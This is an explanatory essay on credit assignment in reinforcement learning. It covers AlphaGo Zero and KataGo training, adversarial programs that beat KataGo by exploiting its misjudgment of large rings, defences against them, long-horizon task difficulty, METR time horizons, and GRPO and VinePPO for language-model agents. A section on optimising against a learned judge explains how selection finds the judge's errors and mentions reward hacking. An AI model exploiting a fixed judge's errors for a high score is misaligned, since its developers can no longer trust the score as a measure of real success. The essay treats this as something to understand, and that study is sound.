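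The original AlphaGo used search mainly to play better after its networks were trained. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, made search part of the training. It started with random parameters and no human games. It used a single network to output both the move probabilities π(a|s) and the value v, and it used no fast playouts.

In each position of a game against itself, AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose a move according to how many simulations each one had received. For every position it stored the search's preferences and, once the game was over, the result z. Training then reduced this loss:

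loss = (z − v)² − Σ f(a) · log π(a|s) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term moves the predicted value towards the game's result, following the Monte Carlo rule. The second term moves the network's initial move probabilities towards those produced by the search, where f(a) is the share of the search that went to move a. The last term discourages extreme parameters. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better moves to imitate and better games to learn values from. Some researchers later used this loop, in which a network's fast judgements are trained to match the results of its slower search, as a model for assisting human judgement.

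AlphaGo Zero uses the final result only to train its value estimate, which guides the search. The search then produces a separate training target for each move, so no move is reinforced just because it was part of a won game. As Jang explains to Patel, tree search looks for a better option at every move instead of trying to divide up the credit for a win. If the program blundered in a game that it went on to win, the search can still favor a different move in that position, and the network will learn to favor it too.

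That only works if the values are roughly right, since a search guided by bad values would lead to bad moves. Jang explains that the network first learns to evaluate positions near the end of a game, which are easy because little can still change. Searches from slightly earlier positions then reach positions it already evaluates well, so its values become reliable for earlier and earlier positions. The middle game is the hardest to evaluate, since an empty board is close to even and a nearly full one is close to decided.

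AlphaGo Zero added random variation to the network's preferences at the start of each search, so that the search might try any legal move. To guard against noise in the results, a new version of the network began generating games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the current best. A version that was only as good as the current best would score that high by luck about 2 percent of the time.

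AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, the same network was rated only 3,055, so most of its advantage over earlier programs still depended on looking ahead.

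Memorising game results had spoiled AlphaGo's first value network, but it was no longer a serious problem. Silver and colleagues drew training positions from anywhere in the most recent 500,000 games, with no limit of one per game. They say that learning both to predict the result and to imitate the search gave the network a more general representation of the board. This makes sense, since all the positions in a game share one result but each has its own search to imitate.

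### More information from the same result

Learning values was still slow, because each game supplied, as Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, puts it, "only one noisy binary result". Wu's program KataGo gets more out of the final position. The winner is whoever has more points, and each point on the board belongs to one player or the other at the end. KataGo's network therefore learns to predict the final owner of every point and the final score, as well as the winner. The ownership part of the loss is:

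− w · Σ o(l, p) · log ô(l, p)

The sum runs over every point l and both players p. Here o is 1 if the player ends up with the point, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it. ô is the network's prediction of o, and w is a weight.

Suppose Black loses because the network misjudged a group in the lower left. The loss alone shows only that something on the board was worse than it looked. Comparing the network's predictions with the ownership target shows large errors in the lower left and small ones elsewhere, so training mainly corrects the network's judgment of that area. Wu suggests that, whenever a quantity is built from smaller parts, training a network to predict the parts along with the whole is likely to help. An older program, NeuroGo, also learned to predict territory, using the TD rule, but it never got beyond a weak amateur level.

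To measure the benefit, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one technique at a time. Without the ownership and score targets, the program reached 1,139 Elo instead of 1,329 and needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength, the largest effect among the six techniques he tested. These figures are approximate and come from short runs. The speedup is far smaller than the 361-fold increase in answers per game, presumably because neighbouring points usually belong to the same group and end up with the same owner.

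Denser feedback often brings back the measurement problem, as rewarding a player for every captured stone would. KataGo's ownership target avoids this because the network only predicts who will own each point and gets no reward for owning it. The target is also an exact record of how the game ended, so it can't conflict with the result.

Another of Wu's techniques varies how long the program searches on each turn, because learning values and learning moves require different kinds of data. A game yields only one result however carefully the program plays it, so many quick games help the program learn values. Slower games are better for learning moves, since the program can learn from each full search. KataGo initially gave a quarter of its turns a full search of 600 simulations and the rest a quick search of 100, and it trained only on the positions with a full search. Without this mixture,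 it needed about 1.37 times as much training.

Since 2020 KataGo has also revived a method close to TD(λ). The KataGo project's notes on its methods describe extra training targets that average the search's evaluations over roughly the next 6, 16 and 50 turns. These averages are less noisy than the final result but include any errors the search makes. The notes report that these targets sped up learning slightly in a partial test.

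Together, these techniques greatly reduced the computation needed for training. KataGo's main run in 2019 lasted 19 days and used at most 28 graphics processors and 4.2 million games. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of DeepMind's method, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

### What this success depends on

Go has three properties that make these methods work, and few other long tasks have all of them.

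A program can simulate Go perfectly. Silver and colleagues list complete knowledge of the rules first among the things someone would have to replace to apply AlphaGo Zero to a different game. The search uses the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, and because the program plays both sides, it also has a good model of its opponent. Searching ahead is much harder in the video game StarCraft. Jang told Patel that developers instead trained a separate program, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to beat one fixed opponent, and then used its choices as lessons for the main program. The main program still gets a better move to imitate in each situation, but producing that move takes another round of trial and error.

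Go programs can also play many games quickly. At 0.4 seconds per move and about 200 moves per game, AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games contain some 12 years of thinking time, which DeepMind fitted into three days by playing many games in parallel. Humans playing that many three-hour games one after another would need almost 1,700 years. The program can try terrible moves without harming anyone. The cost of training has kept falling. Jang spent about $3,000 on the final training run of his own program, though it had the advantage of practising against KataGo's finished networks.

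Finally, the result of a finished game is certain. Under the rules people use, the score is unclear if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so AlphaGo Zero trained under a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final position. To save time, it resigned games that looked lost, which replaced the true result with its own estimate. DeepMind therefore had it play a tenth of its games to the end, and set the threshold for resigning so that it would resign fewer than 5 percent of the games it could have won. This check was possible only because the program could always get the true result by playing a few more moves.

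A network can learn wrong values for kinds of positions that rarely come up when it plays itself, even though the final result of each game is certain. KataGo's later networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described opponents that beat them by exploiting such errors.

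## Can a program that plays better than any human still misjudge a position?

A Go program learns from the results of earlier games to forecast its chance of winning. Superhuman strength shows that these forecasts are good on average in positions from ordinary games. In other positions they can be badly wrong, and the program may keep forecasting an almost certain win until the move before a disaster.

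### How a weak player beats KataGo

The clearest evidence comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary learned much as KataGo does, but by playing against KataGo instead of itself. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary exploited something close to a bug. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the rules for computer Go counted the adversary as ahead, then passed too, which ended the game. The team stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass early, and trained another adversary against the patched program. This one exploited a flaw in KataGo's judgement. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring.

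KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to an adversary, a program trained to beat it, even when running 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to outplay the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 percent, then fell sharply, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. The danger had been on the board for many moves, and a human player would have seen and avoided it.

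Searching further ahead helped only a little. The adversary won 82 percent of 50 games against KataGo at a million simulations per move, and 72 percent of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The search uses the same network to evaluate most of the positions it reaches, so it repeats the network's error unless it reaches the capture.

People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of his games against a KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

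### How far retraining helped

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By the following May, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. After more training against the new networks, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

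Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against attackers trained specifically to beat it. The first was the KataGo developers' own defence, after another year of training. For the second, they alternated between retraining KataGo against the latest adversary and retraining the adversary against the new KataGo, for nine rounds.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network might have learned a local test of whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players.

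| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker, with the defender using 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|
| Training games started from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers still won by capturing rings. The vision transformer also lost this way, so convolution is not the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. If neither player has learned how to attack a ring, misjudging one never loses a game, so the results can't correct the error.

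Retraining made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version when that version used 512 simulations per move, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computation. But each defence worked against the attacks already found and carried over poorly to variants that look much the same to a human. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, but nobody has shown this.

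### Positions with a known right answer

The adversary's games are strange, so they may not show whether KataGo also errs when no opponent is trying to confuse it. Martin Müller's group at the University of Alberta tested it without such an opponent, on endgames where a solver can prove which moves win. The solver analyses each unfinished part of the board separately and then combines the results, which works when the parts are independent of one another.

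In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo on 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each puzzle, White moves first and can win by half a point, but usually only one or two first moves are correct. A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58.2 percent of the puzzles without search and in 73.6 percent with a small search of 100 simulations. With the same 100 simulations, it found one in 98.3 percent of 126 mostly easier positions, many of which had four or more winning moves.

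More search did not close the gap. As Husna and Müller raised the limit to 102,400 simulations, KataGo's success rate on the puzzles first rose and then fell. Part of the fall may be due to chance, because each puzzle counts for 4.5 percentage points and KataGo's choices vary from run to run. But several puzzles remained unsolved at every level of search.

In one endgame puzzle, White has a single winning move, so its true chance of winning is 100 percent. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, reports that KataGo estimated this chance at 30 to 34 percent. A search of 200,000 simulations did not correct the estimate, and KataGo switched among three losing moves. In another puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 simulations, then switched to a losing one.

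The group also had KataGo play against the solver from 120 positions that White can win. As White, the solver won all 120 games, while KataGo won 109. KataGo used only a small search in these games, with 100 simulations per move according to Husna's thesis, *Analyzing KataGo* (2024), or 500 according to the paper based on it. Its mistakes often involved long corridors of territory, where several moves have nearly equal values, and it tended to choose a simple capture worth slightly less. Errors this small seldom change who wins an ordinary game, which may be why training on results has not removed them.

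The group's earlier tests in chess link these errors to delay. Leela Chess Zero, a program built on the same method as AlphaGo Zero, made some mistakes in endgames with a known solution. Each mistake had a "decision depth", the distance to the checkmate that separates the right move from the wrong one. Even a small search removed every mistake with a decision depth below 35, leaving only those with more distant consequences.

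Smaller programs show a similar pattern. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained one on Connect Four, a game that computers have solved completely. It matched the solver on 78.5 percent of moves but made at least one mistake in each of 60 games. Its first mistake usually came within the first few moves, when the result was furthest away. The solver ranks quicker wins above slower ones, so some of these mistakes may not have changed the result.

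Some of the worst errors probably occur because the network saw few similar positions in training. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, tested a different Go network on problems about whether a group of stones can survive. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, it gave 0.99 to the side that was going to lose. The solution involved letting the opponent capture several stones and then capturing back in the space they left. Shih and colleagues suspect this kind of sequence was rare in the training data. Search did help here, eventually lowering the value from 0.99 to −0.95 in one such problem.

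### Training on a single hard problem

If unfamiliarity causes such errors, training on the unfamiliar positions should reduce them. In 2019, David Wu tried this on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed in Go. Its shapes are very unusual, and some early choices have effects a hundred moves later. Wu wrote in a post for Jane Street that all earlier engines, including his own, missed many of the key moves.

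Wu took the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained it for another week on 28 graphics processors. About 70 percent of the new games started from the problem or from positions that could arise in it, and the rest were ordinary games, to preserve its general strength. KataGo received the positions that human analysts had studied but not their opinions about the best moves. Wu also adjusted the compensation points so that KataGo evaluated each starting position as even. Otherwise one side would have won nearly every game, and the results would have given little information about precise play.

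KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days. By the end it had confirmed most of the human analysts' surprising tactics and proposed three new moves. Black wins by three points in the best human line, but in KataGo's line White wins by two, or at least by one.

The retrained network still made errors. In some lines, its estimates differed greatly from the results when it played those lines out. In others, it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on the right move. Later work supports its overall answer. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2026), a website about the problem, describes two networks that were trained by very different approaches and both predict that White wins by two points. Its author found one network's mistakes by having it play against the other, since a network that misjudges a position may not expose the error when it plays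 itself.

A week of training corrected KataGo's judgement of one problem because someone already knew which positions it misjudged and could generate new results from them. Wu left open whether a more general remedy exists.

### What Shin Jinseo's handicap match showed

Shin Jinseo lost the first game of his two-stone match against KataGo in July 2026 but won the match. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his initial lead in the third game as 18½ points and his chance of winning as 99 percent.

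Shin planned to keep that lead. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a newspaper report on the second game, says that Shin chose a long, standard opening sequence to leave KataGo less room for a comeback. In the middle of the game he thought for a time that he was losing, but he won by 4½ points. He avoided heavy fighting in the third game and won by 11½. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

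The result impressed Go players because KataGo had won most of its earlier two-stone games against professionals. But three games is a small sample. A player with only a 30 percent chance of winning each game would win at least two of the three about 22 percent of the time.

A handicap match measures the gap in strength between two players under particular conditions. In the two games it lost, KataGo made up about 13 points of Shin's lead in one and 7 in the other, which suggests that it still played better than Shin, but not by enough to overcome a two-stone handicap. These figures are rough, because a player who is safely ahead may give up points to avoid risk.

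Losing such a game is not evidence that KataGo misjudged a position. It started from a position that it should lose against good enough play, so even a perfect judge could have lost. Shin's defeat in the first game does not refute the 99 percent estimate either, because an engine's estimate of this kind assumes that both sides will play about as well as the engine, and Shin does not. Showing that KataGo misjudged a position would require checking a particular estimate against a solver or a much deeper analysis.

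The match is also weak evidence about KataGo's blind spots, because Shin steered towards calm positions, where KataGo's estimates are most reliable. Shin, the world's best player, needed two extra stones to win, while an expert who knew about the rings could beat KataGo even after giving it nine.

### Why optimising against a judge finds its errors

A learned judge can be accurate on nearly every position and still be a poor target for training, because a system that selects for high scores tends to choose positions the judge overrates. Suppose a judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a program picks a move at random, the expected error is zero. If it picks the highest-rated of 100 equally good moves, that move's rating will be about 12.5 points too high on average. With 1,000 moves, it will be about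 16 points too high.

Choosing from more options makes this bias worse, even though the judge has not changed. The calculation also assumes mild errors, but KataGo's error about rings was close to 100 points, and people had used the program for years without reporting it. An adversary trained to win found the error because such a weak player could beat KataGo only in positions that KataGo misjudged.

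In ordinary self-play, the final result of each game helps correct the network's misjudgments. If the network overrates a kind of position and the program steers towards it, the program starts losing those games, and training lowers the estimate. This correction requires an opponent that can exploit the error and a result that comes soon enough to be used. Reward hacking can arise when a system trains against a fixed judge, with no such opponent and no later result to check the judge.

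## How does the problem grow with the length of the task?

A learner can correct its mistakes only if it gets enough results, and longer tasks make this harder. They add random variation, make success rarer, reduce how much each result reveals about each action, and delay the result. These effects grow at very different rates as tasks get longer.

### Noise from the rest of the episode

Suppose a van driver makes T deliveries a day. The delivery times vary independently, each with a standard deviation σ of five minutes. A new way of loading the van saves δ = five minutes at one stop. The firm wants to detect this saving but knows only the driver's total working time.

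The variances of independent quantities add up, so the total has a variance of Tσ². The formula used earlier to compare two Go moves gives the number of days needed with each way of loading:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 2Tσ² ÷ δ² ≈ 15.7 × T × (σ/δ)²

The firm needs 157 days with each method when there are 10 stops and 1,570 days when there are 100, although the saving is the same. Timing the one stop directly would take about 16 days.

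The same growth occurs with a pass-or-fail result, even though the variance of such a result can never exceed 0.25. Suppose the firm records only whether the driver gets back by a deadline that he meets on half of all days. Saving five minutes raises his chance of meeting it by about 0.4 × δ ÷ (σ√T), which is four percentage points for 100 stops. The number of days needed is inversely proportional to the square of this change, so it is again proportional to T, and about 57 percent larger than before.

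This is the mildest of the four difficulties. The firm can also use the same days to test changes at other stops, if it varies them independently, just as one game of Go gives weak evidence about all of its moves. In many real tasks, however, the contributions are not independent, because an early action changes what later ones can achieve, so the noise may grow faster or slower than T.

### Success becomes rare

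If one failed step ruins the task and steps fail independently, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes a T-step task with probability p^T.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would need about 23,000 attempts, on average, to complete a 1,000-step task once. Until it succeeds, every attempt scores zero, whether it fails immediately or after 900 good steps, so the scores can't be used to tell better attempts from worse ones.

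Agents that notice and fix their mistakes do much better than the table suggests. Suppose an agent gets 95 percent of steps right and fixes four-fifths of its errors before they do any harm. Its effective reliability is then 99 percent per step, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 0.6 percent to 37 percent.

### One bit per episode

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the chance of success is p, the result carries on average:

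H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Each result also provides less information when success is rare. A result provides 0.95 bits on average when the agent succeeds 37 percent of the time, but only 0.05 bits when it succeeds 0.6 percent of the time.

Suppose a task has 100 steps with two options at each, and no advance sign of which is right. Learning the right option at every step takes 100 bits, so an agent that sees only whether each episode succeeded or failed needs at least 100 episodes, and in practice far more. Finding a single fatal error among 100 steps takes only about 6.6 bits. Programmers do this to find the change that broke a program. They test the version halfway through its history, then halfway through the half that must contain the fault, and so on, finding it in about seven tests. The method works only if they can go back to any earlier version and test it reliably.

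The one-bit limit applies only to the result, and the agent can learn more from what it observes during the task. For example, a failed programming task may produce an error message that identifies the faulty line. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents. They found that researchers respond to uninformative final scores by scoring individual steps, in both training and evaluation.

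### Results that take a year

Running many attempts in parallel reduces noise but does not remove the wait for results, because a learner improves in rounds. In each round, it acts with its current policy, waits for the results, and updates the policy. AlphaGo completed 10,000 rounds of REINFORCE training in a day. If each result took a year, those rounds would take 10,000 years, even with all the games in each round running in parallel. Parallel attempts also require many copies of the task, which don't exist for most companies and ecosystems.

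By the time a slow result arrives, developers may have replaced the system that produced it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Developers could still train a newer model on the old records, but that model would act differently and reach situations the records do not cover.

### What discounting does to distant consequences

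Because discounting gives distant steps less weight, it also limits the noise they add. If each step adds independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the discounted return is at most σ² ÷ (1 − γ²), however long the episode. With γ = 0.99, this limit is about 50σ², the same variance as an undiscounted sum over about 50 steps.

Discounting changes the goal the agent learns. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 2 that arrives after 100 steps counts as 0.73, so the agent learns to choose a reward of 1 now instead. If its designers wanted the larger reward, more data will not correct this choice.

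The severity of discounting depends on what counts as a step. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software task in which agents used about 131,000 tokens per episode. If each token were a step and γ were 0.99, the weight of the final reward at the first token would be about 10^−572. For the reward to keep even half its weight, γ would have to be about 0.999995. Developers of language models therefore commonly set γ to 1 and accept the noise.

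### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues at Johannes Kepler University Linz designed RUDDER (released in 2018, final version published in 2019) to remove the delay without ignoring distant consequences. They proved that TD learning corrects a wrong estimate exponentially more slowly as the number of steps of delay grows. The three-position example showed this on a small scale, with the correction halving at each step back even when the updates came in the best order. They also proved that under the Monte Carlo rule, the randomness of one delayed reward can add variance to the estimates for exponentially many earlier actions.

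RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network, which reads an episode one step at a time, to predict the final return. It then replaces the delayed reward with the change in this prediction:

new reward at step t = ĝ(t) − ĝ(t−1)

Here ĝ(t) is the return that the network predicts after seeing the episode up to step t. Suppose an agent must find a key, cross a maze and open a door to earn a reward of 1. The prediction starts at 0.1, rises to 0.9 when the agent picks up the key, and reaches 1 when the door opens. The agent now receives 0.8 when it picks up the key, instead of only after crossing the maze. The new rewards, including the initial 0.1, still add up to 1, so the best policies stay the same. If the redistribution is perfect, the expected future reward is zero at every step, and the agent can judge an action by the average immediate reward it brings.

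On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than the Monte Carlo rule, and exponentially faster than TD(λ) and Monte Carlo tree search. When added to a standard algorithm for Atari video games, it improved scores most in games where points come late, such as Bowling and Venture.

RUDDER does not solve the problem of rare success, because the network still has to learn its predictions from the original results. Align-RUDDER, a later method from the same group, learns from a few demonstrations and is meant for tasks where an agent almost never succeeds by itself. It mined a diamond in Minecraft, though not often. RUDDER's network may also reward actions that are correlated with success but don't cause it. If successful agents usually pick up a lamp along with the key, for example, it may reward them for picking up the lamp. An agent can eventually correct this error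 if it learns from whole returns, but not if it relies only on the immediate rewards.

### Theory in which length hardly matters

Some theoretical results suggest that long tasks need not require more episodes than short ones. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked whether the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy must grow with the length of the task, called the horizon H. For a fair comparison, they fixed the largest possible total reward at 1 for every H. The known guarantees for existing methods allowed for such growth, but nobody had proved it unavoidable.

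Wang, Du and colleagues answered in 2020, in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, that the number needs to grow only with the logarithm of H. Their result covers tabular problems, where the agent can keep a separate record for every situation and action. Their method required too much computation to be practical. In 2021 Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du gave an efficient one. With S situations, A actions and K episodes, the agent's total shortfall compared with the best policy is at most about:

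√(S · A · K) + S² · A

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and H appears only in those factors. Lengthening the task from 100 steps to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm of H. When K is large, the bound is about as good as any method can achieve in a one-step problem with S situations.

The van example still holds because it concerns finding a policy within 1 percent of the best total, which doesn't require detecting every small improvement. A saving at one of 100 stops hardly affects the total. Besides the result, the algorithms record which situation follows each action, and a longer episode contains more of these observations. They can work out a plan from these records, much as someone with a map can plan a route without having driven it. They avoid the problem of rare success by deliberately trying actions they have seldom taken, instead of waiting to succeed by luck.

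Whether this applies to real agents depends on whether their tasks meet the assumptions. Any pass-or-fail task satisfies the bound on total reward, but the requirement that situations recur is much harder to meet. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, so S · A exceeds the number of games anyone could play. For a language-model agent, the situation includes everything it has read and written so far, which almost never repeats exactly. A neural network can treat similar situations alike, but these theorems don't guarantee that it will do so correctly. In many tasks S also grows with the horizon, so the bound still grows with the length of the task.

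The results also assume that the same action in the same situation has the same probable consequences at step 10 and at step 10,000. If the rules can differ at every step, the number of episodes needed again grows in proportion to H. For example, the rules change for a company whose competitors adapt to its decisions.

Finally, the agent must be able to see the situation it is in. Zhang's survey of credit assignment gives a simple example of an agent that cannot. The agent takes an action exactly when some hidden condition holds, and the task always succeeds. Its records are equally consistent with the action helping on average and with the action doing harm, and no number of further records of the same kind can show which is true.

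Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems measure learning in episodes rather than time or money. If a task is a hundred times longer, an agent that needs the same number of episodes still has to take a hundred times as many steps. The theorems show that length by itself is not the main obstacle. Long tasks are harder to learn when their situations are new, partly hidden or governed by changing rules.

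### How long are the tasks now?

Language-model training has moved towards much longer episodes. An answer to a school-level mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, according to Zhang. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 per problem in a 2025 mathematics competition. Agents that use tools take between 10 and more than 100 turns, each made up of a model response and a reply from the environment, and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. The 131,000-token software task took about 64 turns. If an agent had to get all 64 right, it would have a 53 percent chance of success with 99 percent reliability per turn, and a 4 percent chance with 95 percent reliability. The single pass-or-fail result for that task covers about 260 times as many tokens as a result for the school-level problem.

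The research nonprofit METR measures a task's length by the hours a human expert needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

In March 2026 Cotra put Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can finish tasks that take a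 person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more certain than the lengths. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase in human time is much easier from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

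METR's figures also allow a rough test of the p^T model. If an agent had a constant chance of a fatal error per hour of work, its 50 percent horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's May figures for these horizons were about 12 hours and 1.5 hours, a ratio of eight. Success therefore falls more gradually with length than p^T predicts. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Outcome-based training can compare successes with failures only on the tasks with mixed results.

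Agents are less reliable on the work that companies give them. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The March figures were 23 and 13 percent, but part of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks researchers delegated. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used company data to estimate 80 percent horizons for real research work. Faisal reports Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and says estimates based on METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times longer.

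The kind of task probably explains part of this gap. Most of METR's original tasks had clear criteria that a program could check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Automatic checks can also be wrong. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes.

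A task can be long in METR's sense without a long wait for its result. A program can test a week's worth of code soon after an agent finishes it, so developers can collect thousands of these test results. But the agent's code might pass every test and still use a file format that causes problems a year later.

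## How are language-model agents given credit for single steps?

Automatic tests can give developers thousands of results, but each result is only a pass or fail for a whole attempt, which may contain 100,000 tokens. Training has to turn that result into a change in the probability of each token. The simplest methods give every token in an attempt the same credit, as REINFORCE does with a player's moves in a game of Go. Newer methods try to identify the steps that affected the result.

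### One score for a whole attempt

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If R(i) is the score of attempt i, every token of that attempt gets the advantage:

A(i) = ( R(i) − mean of R ) ÷ standard deviation of R

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each token in a successful attempt gets a credit of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each token in a failed attempt gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

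A failed attempt may contain many correct steps. For example, an agent might find the bug in a program, write the correct fix, and then break another file with its last command. GRPO gives −0.58 to every token of that attempt, including the tokens from the correct steps. As with REINFORCE, these errors in credit tend to cancel over many attempts.

GRPO also doesn't account for how the agent's chances of success change during an attempt. It uses the group's mean score, which estimates the value of the starting situation, as the baseline for every step. If an agent reaches a point from which it succeeds nine times in ten, the easy steps that remain deserve little credit, but they get the same +1.73 as the step that brought it there.

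The agent learns nothing from a group if all the attempts in it get the same score. An agent with a 0.6 percent chance of success, as in the 100-step example earlier, fails all 16 attempts in a group about 91 percent of the time (0.994^16). A group of 256 would contain at least one success about 79 percent of the time, but it would require 16 times as many attempts.

Despite these weaknesses, GRPO raised the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on school-level math problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on competition problems. Zhang argues that equal credit is tolerable for a single written answer, which contains few critical decisions, but fails for agents that take 100 turns. He cites experiments in which agents trained this way began repeating themselves.

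### Restarting from the middle of an attempt

GRPO replaced an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the value of each point in the text. In principle, this network solves the problem of the fixed baseline. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested how well it works in practice.

Researchers estimated the true value at many points in a model's solutions to mathematics problems by having the model finish the solution 256 times from each point. Then they gave the value network five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether it rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than the one-in-five rate expected by chance.

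The same network looked well trained by a standard statistical check, since its predictions explained 70 to 90 percent of the variation in results. A network can probably do that by recognising which problems are easy, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one in the same problem. The trained network's errors also grew in the later steps of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the early steps, which vary less, much as AlphaGo's first value network memorised who had won each game.

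VinePPO estimates the value of a point in the model's solution without a value network. It has the model complete the solution from that point nine times and uses the share of correct answers as the value. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If three of nine completions are correct before a step and six of nine after it, every token in that step gets an advantage of +0.33. The standard error of that figure is about 0.22, so a single estimate is rough, but it isn't systematically too high or too low.

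Most of the measured steps had an advantage close to zero, and only a few decided whether the model would solve the problem.

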